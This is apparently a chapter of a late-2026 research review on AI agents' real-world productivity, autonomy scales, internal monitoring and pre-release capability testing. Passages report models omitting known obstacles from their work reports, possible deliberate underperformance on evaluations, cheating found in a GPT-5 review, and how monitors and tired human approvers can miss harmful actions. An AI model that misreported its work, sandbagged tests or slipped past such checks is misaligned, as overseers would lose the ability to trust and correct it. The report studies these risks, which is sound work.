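Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same question themselves and might have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 are well below the borderline, and a further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, failed in nearly all the same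 ways. This is good evidence that models of mid-2026 could do the engineering for a research project but lacked the judgement to direct it. It doesn't show how newer models would do, or how much of AI development needs such judgement.

### Software teams

Agents are most widely used in software, where researchers also have the best data on output. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

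METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The 19% slowdown in the first trial therefore applies to very experienced developers using early-2025 tools, and METR has no reliable estimate for newer tools.

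Company records show larger gains, but the cause is less certain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go in. The average rose from 21.2 per developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

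Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and attribute a factor of 1.46 to AI. Two stricter methods give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard the company as a best case, because it paid for AI tools without limits.

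The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. But the count doesn't measure the value of the extra code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

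These figures are compatible if writing code is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 36% of the labour behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while the rest of the work (deciding what to build, reviewing it, testing it and fitting it into the existing product) takes as long as before. The total labour per release falls by 23%, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. This calculation is only an illustration. Some of the extra activity may also be code that nobody needed.

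The records from He and colleagues show how one of these other steps, review, became a bottleneck. The number of pull requests at the company tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

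The company thus kept up its speed partly by having people check less. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, this measure does not capture security holes, outages or code that will be hard to maintain, and less careful reviewers may find fewer faults to reverse.

Studies of other projects point to the same bottleneck. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for code written by people.

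Agents also raised output much less in old code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated gain was 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference. Still, a firm whose main product is 15 years old will probably gain less than the average.

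### Company surveys

Surveys cover far more firms than these studies but provide weaker evidence. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who report any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

That pattern could reflect gains in activity that don't carry through to the final product, or a delay of a year or two between spending on agents and earning anything from them. Respondents report on their own companies, and few firms can separate AI's effect on profit from the effects of other changes that year. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI.

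Spending on freelancers is another measure of demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects on the platform have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies benefit if clients see AI as creating work for freelancers. The finding also covers only posted projects, so it may miss jobs that clients give to agents instead.

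## What do AI companies' own records show about unassisted work?

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks prepared for a test. An AI company can also count how often agents finish the work its own staff give them. OpenAI published such counts in two posts, on 6 September and 18 November 2026, and Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. In these records, agents often fail at much shorter tasks than METR's time horizons suggest. Part of the difference comes from how each organisation measures a task.

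### How OpenAI counts a success

The tasks come from real sessions in which members of OpenAI's research organisation used coding agents. OpenAI calls all of these people researchers, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its usage data cover most of their agent use. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that reviews the sessions, judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, such as two to four hours, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks.

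The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents clearly complete 40 of 100 tasks, clearly fail 40 and leave 20 in doubt, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The true rate is probably below 50%, because doubtful outcomes are most common in work that is hard to check, where agents tend to be weaker. OpenAI also left out any point on its trend chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, and it acknowledges that such success rates are complex to develop and validate.

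The two posts also define success differently. In September, a task could count as a success even if a person had intervened, and OpenAI reported interventions separately. The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The two sets of figures therefore can't be combined into one trend line.

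### How often agents finish alone

OpenAI reports that unassisted success rose in both of the longer time bands.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate doubled in the first band and nearly tripled in the second, but agents still failed or needed help in most cases. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing progress, so it deserves credit for publishing such modest figures.

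Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table adds two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November post.

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
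| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run mostly reads logs and notices when something goes wrong. Code for serving models has to work with a large existing system, and a fault may appear only under heavy use. Task length could also explain some of the difference, if monitoring requests tend to be shorter. Success rates vary less across broader categories. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure between August and October.

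Consistent with the high rate for technical questions, OpenAI also observed that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and that one team stopped holding them.

In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the intervention data because the definition includes human direction and sets no success rate.

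### Poor code and weak judgement

The researchers complained mainly about quality and judgement. Some said that agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and produce "AI slop" that people must review closely before using it at scale, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Work that looked finished could also contain mistakes that took substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar. A classifier might miss such mistakes, which would affect the success rates.

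OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar distinction earlier in the year in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. He said AI now takes a weekend to complete experiments that once took him a week of coding, but he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

OpenAI also asked who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said their idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the central ideas they named. These accounts rely on memory, and it is hard to say who had an idea that emerged from a long exchange. One researcher had no confidence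 that people would keep their advantage for long.

Despite the complaints, researchers value the agents highly. In one small poll, 27 of 28 preferred OpenAI's latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. These answers are hypothetical and come from people who build the product, but usage also suggests that researchers value the agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices.

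Unassisted success is a poor measure of how much agents speed up research, because users can catch failures and step in. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This report later covers both that estimate and Anthropic's own index of how much research its models lead, which measures neither unassisted success nor the pace of capability gains.

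### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the company records to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He estimates the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For OpenAI, his estimate is about 16 minutes, which he adjusted upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. From Google DeepMind's chart, he gets about nine minutes. That chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

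He compares these figures with estimates derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubles roughly every five ECI points, so he can estimate a model's horizon from its ECI score even if METR has never measured it. The resulting estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times their respective real-world figures.

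The 16-minute figure is plausible. OpenAI's two published bands allow a rough check with METR's logistic curve, if the midpoint of each band (on a logarithmic scale) represents all its tasks.

| Horizon from the two bands | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

This check doesn't account for impossible requests, and it has to extend the curve far below two hours to reach 80%, which makes the 80% horizon sensitive to small changes in the data. If October's rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. At 37%, it would have been just under 10 minutes. Either change would have moved the 50% horizon by only a few minutes. Naam had more data, because OpenAI's September chart has more time bands than the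 two used here, but a ratio as precise as 33 still suggests more certainty than the data can support.

The nine-hour benchmark figure is also uncertain, because it comes from extrapolating a relationship between two scores. It is more than twice the 80% horizon of about 4 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. Those 4 hours are about 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. This probably understates the gap, since Mythos Preview dates from the spring and OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October.

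### What could explain the gap

Human working time means different things in the two sources. METR's testers, who are new to each project, may take up to ten times as long as an expert. If OpenAI's estimates describe someone who knows the code, a task estimated at 16 minutes could take one of METR's testers up to 160 minutes. This is the largest single explanation, but even a tenfold difference leaves gaps of about 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google. Naam makes the same point.

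How much of the tenfold correction applies also depends on whose working time the estimates describe. If the classifier estimated how long a competent outsider would take, its estimates would already be close to METR's scale, and little or none of the correction would apply. OpenAI could check this by timing its own staff on a sample of the tasks.

At 50% success, a tenfold difference in working speed could explain the gap, because OpenAI's rough horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes is about a seventh of Mythos Preview's 16 hours or more. The newer models in OpenAI's records would probably have longer benchmark horizons, which would widen the gap. Still, Naam's comparison would be much weaker at 50% than at the 80% he chose.

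Ambiguous requests especially affect results at that level. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. In the October figures, correcting for impossible requests would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26 if they made up 10% of the total, and to about 44 if they made up 20%. Faults in the requests could therefore explain a factor of two or three, but not 33, and Naam has already adjusted for them.

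Real work also includes vague requests, and an agent should often ask what they mean, as a colleague would. If OpenAI counts the answer as an intervention, an agent that asks a sensible question loses credit for an unassisted success, while one that guesses correctly gets it. The problem rarely arises in METR's tasks because their instructions are clear.

People may also step in when they don't need to. A researcher might change the goal halfway through, or correct an error that the agent would have found a minute later. Suppose half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October still involved help. The unassisted rate of 35% would then imply a total success rate of 70%. If a quarter of the helped successes would have happened anyway, agents could have completed about 44% of the tasks alone. The same proportional increase in the shorter band would again put the 80% horizon at about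 44 minutes. That would cut the gap from 33-fold to 12-fold, and a tenfold difference in working speed would account for most of the rest. But both assumptions are generous, and the published figures don't show that they are true at the same time.

Classifier errors could bias the result in either direction. If the classifier misjudges one outcome in ten at random, an agent that completes 90% of short tasks appears to complete 82%, and one that completes 35% of long tasks appears to complete 38%. Random errors therefore lower high success rates and make the 80% horizon look shorter than it is. If the classifier is too lenient, the true horizon is shorter than the measured one and the gap is wider. Leniency seems more likely, since researchers had to correct work that looked finished and the Remote Labor Index's automated judge was lenient.

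Newer models could make this problem worse. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A classifier that relies on an agent's own summary would then count more failures as successes. OpenAI released these models in November, so the finding matters more for later reports than for the figures up to October.

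The researchers' choice of tasks does less to explain why success rates are so low. People tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, which would make agents look better than they are across research as a whole and hide part of the gap. But someone running several agents may give one a task it is unlikely to complete, because a failure takes little of their own time. A researcher may also fix simple five-minute faults personally and delegate only the short tasks that look awkward. Delegating this way would lower success rates on short tasks, where the 80% horizon lies, but the posts don't show how common it is.

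The rest of the gap is probably a real difference in difficulty. Work inside a company depends on undocumented decisions, unreliable internal tools and code that other people are changing, and METR's original tasks had little of this. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't justify leaving an agent alone with several hours of real work. But the records don't establish a fixed conversion rate of 33 or 41. Google and OpenAI may have defined tasks and success differently, and the spread from 25 to 79% within OpenAI suggests that the rate would vary greatly with the kind of work.

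### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that real-world ability is improving much more slowly than the benchmarks predict. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far less from June to October than METR's trend would suggest.

The rough calculation above supports his view at 80% but much less at 50%. Between March and October, the 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold, implying a doubling time of about 19 months. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced 3.9-fold growth over the same period. Progress in OpenAI's records is therefore slower than METR's trend on both measures, but it appears far slower only on the fragile 80% figure.

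Impossible requests and classifier errors can explain slower growth, since they cap the success rate however good the agent becomes. Changes in what researchers delegate could also have a large effect on the growth rate, in either direction. A constant difference in working speed between experts and METR's testers can't explain the slowdown.

Agents' overall success rate can rise without the agents improving if researchers delegate a larger share of routine tasks. For example, if agents always complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, the overall rate rises from 23 to 46% when routine work grows from 26 to 72% of what researchers delegate. OpenAI reports the same rise for two-to-four-hour tasks. Delegation is unlikely to have shifted that much in seven months, but OpenAI cautions that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement, as Infobae reports. If researchers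 instead delegate harder work as models get better, the overall rate would understate the models' progress.

OpenAI's September post contains evidence for both. OpenAI reports that its researchers were delegating more high-level and long-running tasks, which would hold success rates down. It also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, using Epoch AI's categories, which range from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Between January and August, technical help and monitoring, which had the highest success rates in November, grew notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. The time bands remove some of the effect of longer tasks, but they don't separate types of work, so a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall into the same band.

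OpenAI could separate improvements in its agents from changes in what researchers ask them to do by running each new model on a fixed set of past tasks, with the code as it stood at the time. It could also give agents a random sample of its researchers' tasks, including ones the researchers would normally do themselves, to measure how much of the job agents can do when nobody has chosen the tasks to suit them.

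## How is an agent's degree of autonomy described and measured?

Researchers describe an agent's autonomy based on the user's role, the code that runs the agent, or records of how people use it. They developed these methods because a success rate doesn't show how autonomous an agent is. An agent may work alone because it is good at the job or because nobody is watching it.

Autonomy scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines, and says the levels of driving automation have shaped regulation and industry practice.

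### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by what the user does.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | How the user controls the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Directs everything; the agent acts only on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
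| 4 | Approver | The agent | Helps when the agent is stuck and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Reads the logs and has an emergency off-switch |

The essay illustrates the levels with one agent that is asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 3, the agent might ask the user what the report should look like. At level 4, it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, and at level 5 it simply delivers the report. The model, tools and computer stay the same while the interaction with the user changes, which supports the essay's view that developers can set autonomy separately from capability.

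According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues suggested in an earlier scale that higher levels of autonomy come with more general AI capabilities. They named their levels after the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues used the user's role, so the same label can mean different things. Morris and colleagues' "consultant" is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, but at Feng and colleagues' consultant level, the agent leads and the user advises.

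An autonomy level also doesn't guarantee that a person is involved. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. Two agents could therefore work together at level 2 with nobody supervising either.

The essay proposes measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass mark. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals (level 4), then advice (level 3), and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level is determined by the least user involvement it needed to pass.

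This procedure fits poorly with the essay's own definition. It measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to design. An agent that scores 70% alone and 85% with approvals would be level 5 if the pass mark were 65% and level 4 if the pass mark were 80%. A better model could also raise the agent's level even if the developer changed nothing about when the agent consults the user.

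Feng and colleagues also suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would apply only to the configuration and environment tested, so adding a tool could invalidate it.

### Scoring the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, assess an agent's autonomy by reading the software that runs it. They don't run the agent, so the method is cheap and the agent can't do damage during the assessment. They developed the method for AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and score five attributes, each on a three-level scale.

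Two attributes describe the agent's possible impact. One is the actions available to it, which range from conversation only to running any code it writes. The other is its environment, which ranges from a sandboxed container with limited resources to the open internet and the user's own machine.

The other three cover oversight: how often the agent consults a person, how easily users can see what it is doing, and whether the flow of work is fixed, bounded or open-ended. Many of the scores come directly from settings in the code, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

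Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications. Eight could run arbitrary code, seven had access to both the internet and the local machine, and seven got the highest autonomy score for human involvement. Five were in all three groups. The applications were popular or notable open-source projects, so these proportions may not hold for commercial products.

The raters agreed fairly well overall (kappa 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement was only 0.30 on actions, which probably matter most for potential harm. Developers can also add their own tools outside the framework, which are harder to assess from the code.

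The applications mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests that the people who set a framework's defaults considerably influence how autonomous other people's agents are. One exception, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container.

The method's main weakness, as Feng and colleagues point out, is that code doesn't show how the agent and user interact. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an application can have one agent that talks to the user while many others run without any human input, so finding a person in the loop is weak evidence of how much that person oversees.

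### One coding assistant under both schemes

Consider a coding assistant that runs commands on a programmer's own computer, has internet access, displays its work and stops after a set number of steps. In one version it asks permission before every action. In the other, the programmer has switched off these prompts, but the agent still asks about preferences and checks with the programmer before it ends the session. Applied to this example, the two schemes give roughly these results:

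| | With approval prompts | Without approval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Level by user's role** | 2 (collaborator) | 3 (consultant) |
| **Autonomy score from code** | | |
| Actions | High | High |
| Environment | High | High |
| Flow of work | Middle | Middle |
| Human involvement | Low | Middle |
| Visibility to the user | Low | Low |

A low score for visibility means low autonomy, because the programmer can easily see what the agent is doing.

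Assigning a role-based level requires some judgement. The first version is level 2 if the programmer and the agent share the planning, but level 1 if the programmer does all of it. The second would be level 4 if it stopped only when it was blocked or needed a sign-off. Even then it wouldn't be level 5, because the programmer can still give it new instructions.

The schemes give different weight to the prompts. Switching them off changes the single role-based label but only one of the five code scores. The code scores still reflect the serious damage that the version with prompts could do if the programmer approved the wrong command. Feng and colleagues similarly say of their own levels that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky is about as risky as one that needs none.

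Other changes affect only one of the schemes. If the programmer moves the second version into a container without internet access, its environment score falls but it stays at level 3. If the programmer replaces the model with one that asks fewer questions, the agent may move to level 4 even though its code is the same.

Much of this disagreement is about what the word "autonomy" should cover. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats approval as part of autonomy and reversibility (whether anyone can undo an action) as part of agency. Cihon and colleagues count an agent's possible impact as part of its autonomy. A company needs the impact scores to estimate what an agent could break, and the user's role to work out what its staff will have to do. Neither scheme measures whether a programmer reads each approval prompt before accepting it.

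### What people let Claude Code do

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic examined how much autonomy people give its agents in practice. It used whole sessions from Claude Code, including 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions. It also used 998,481 individual tool calls from customers' own software, which uses Anthropic's models through an API and covers a much wider range of uses. Claude classified the data, and Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could.

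A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median turn took about 45 seconds, and turn lengths below the 99th percentile hardly changed, so the growth was in unusually long turns rather than typical use.

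Growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work, and the product also improved. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. Many new beginners with short tasks could lower the percentile even if existing users did not change their behaviour.

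Users with about 750 sessions of experience let the agent act without any manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for those with fewer than 50. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

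That explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch as many errors as beginners do. Beginners can stop a bad action by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap grew as tasks became more complex. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to request missing credentials or access (12%) or to get approval (11%). In Feng and colleagues' terms, offering a choice treats the user as a consultant, while requesting access or approval treats the user as an approver, so one product can operate at several levels of autonomy. People most often interrupted to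 supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions).

Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises. A user can switch off the approval prompts that the developer made the default, so autonomy is not solely the developer's design choice.

In the API data, 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

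In the sample, 0.8% of actions (about 8,000) seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude also rated risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (potentially substantial harm), and Anthropic reports that the vast majority of actions were low-risk. The riskiest group it lists, with an average rating of 6.0, involved hiding code that steals access keys, though Anthropic believes many of these cases were security tests.

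Anthropic's study covers only its own models, and nearly half the API calls were for software engineering, where users can test results easily. Anthropic couldn't link API calls into sessions, so it may have missed harm that only shows across several steps. It also couldn't tell whether a customer reviewed the results later or whether an apparent financial trade was real.

Anthropic argues that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. Its best evidence is that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and the tasks may have changed over that period. Anthropic also contrasts Claude Code's longest turns with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. As it acknowledges, the two aren't directly comparable,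 because a time horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it could find a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

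Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. In August it led 26%, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated on at least 64% without leading it. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

The rise is large, but it may exaggerate the change in individual tasks. If many tasks were just below the line between collaborating and leading in February, a small improvement could have moved them all across it. The index also can't be compared with OpenAI's figures for unassisted success, because a task can count as led by Claude even if a person made corrections along the way.

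Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. If newer versions of Claude rate more generously, or if staff describe Claude's role differently in their messages, the index could rise without any change in the work. Outside raters could test for this by scoring a sample of the same records from both months.

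At this scale, automated systems monitor the agents and people see only a small part of their work. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of them. These figures don't show how much the monitors missed.

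Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. However, the index measures who does the work, not how fast the work advances. METR estimated the speed-up itself at roughly twofold, as mentioned in the previous section. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, this estimate comes from a November review for which Anthropic gave METR internal data and access to staff, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR attributed about 80% of the current improvement to the use of AI in research, though it considers that share very uncertain.

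METR also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. This is consistent with the index, in which Claude leads about a quarter of the work. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can't fully check the review because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

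### Why more autonomy needn't mean more dependability

An agent can run longer because its work is harder or because it is slow or stuck. The agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times added to its run time with each click. Run time can also fall for reasons unrelated to autonomy. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast, so a 45-minute turn could shrink to as little as 18 minutes with the same human involvement.

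Total agent hours are even harder to interpret, because a person can run several agents at once. By August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. These hours count computation and tool use, not useful work, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the same internal study. In some teams, reading all the output could have taken more than half the working week. The study also found that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, so supervisory work increased as agents ran for longer.

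A different problem with counting approvals is that people pay less attention to each request as requests multiply. Suppose one command in 100 is harmful. A programmer who reviews 20 requests a day might catch half of the harmful ones and let one through every ten days. With 200 requests a day, the same programmer might catch only one in ten and let through almost two a day. The programmer would then let through 18 times as many harmful commands from ten times as many requests, even though the agent is just as dependable as before. A high approval rate is also ambiguous, because it could reflect good proposals or a careless reviewer.

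An agent's autonomy level can rise just because a developer removes a safeguard. For example, the expense agent from the first section would move up a level if its developer removed the approval step, but it would still misread just as many receipts.

### What developers disclose

The AI Agent Index documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. Its 2025 edition covers information available up to the end of that year. It rates chat agents at autonomy levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. It rates enterprise agents at levels 1 to 2 while a company is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once they are deployed.

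Such labels may depend on who assigns them. Feng and colleagues had rated OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, at level 2 earlier in 2025. Browser agents may have become more autonomous in the following months, but the raters may also have applied the levels differently.

Developers disclosed much less about safety than about their products. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, or 56%. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 198 of all 1,350 entries were empty. If the safety entries are part of that total, only about 6% of the others were empty. Of the 13 agents that showed "frontier levels" of autonomy, only four had developers who disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. As with benchmark scores, testing the underlying model alone is a poor substitute for testing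 the agent.

A developer with an empty entry may have run the test and kept the results private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had responded by publication, and four of the 30 had made substantive comments.

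## How is autonomy assessed before a model is released?

Before releasing a powerful model, developers usually test whether it could do serious harm with little or no help from people. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for this testing. The policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict release.

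Evaluators reason backwards from a harmful outcome. METR, for example, worries that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that dangerous abilities appear before anyone has prepared for them. Assessing that risk takes five steps.

1. The evaluators state the harm and how it could come about.

2. They work out which abilities it requires, in this case writing training code, running experiments and choosing which ideas to pursue.

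3. They test for those abilities and try hard to get the model's best performance. Evaluators call this effort elicitation. It can involve a good harness, a large budget, many attempts and a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

4. They compare the results with the threshold, for example a doubling of the pace of research.

5. The developer decides on safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the model, closer monitoring, a limited release or none.

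Developers base their main argument for safety on the second step. If a harm requires several abilities and the model clearly lacks one, strength in the others isn't enough to cause it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for a research project but lacked the judgement to direct it, so they could not have automated research on their own.

However, the argument fails if a person can supply the missing ability. For example, a researcher with good judgement may be able to work much faster with a thousand agents that lack it. METR (2026) made this objection to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which it thought had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

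### Why a failed test is weak evidence

A model that completes a task once without cheating has shown it can do it, but one that fails might still succeed with a different harness, a larger budget or more attempts. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% on the same games with another, so the lower score greatly understated its ability.

Test results also depend on chance. If an agent fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Even a 1% rate would produce about ten successes in 1,000 attempts, and a released model may make far more attempts than that.

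A model might also underperform deliberately, especially if it recognises that it is being tested. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though the review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained and tested the model. These checks make a low score more credible, but they depend on the model's written reasoning and the company's answers being accurate.

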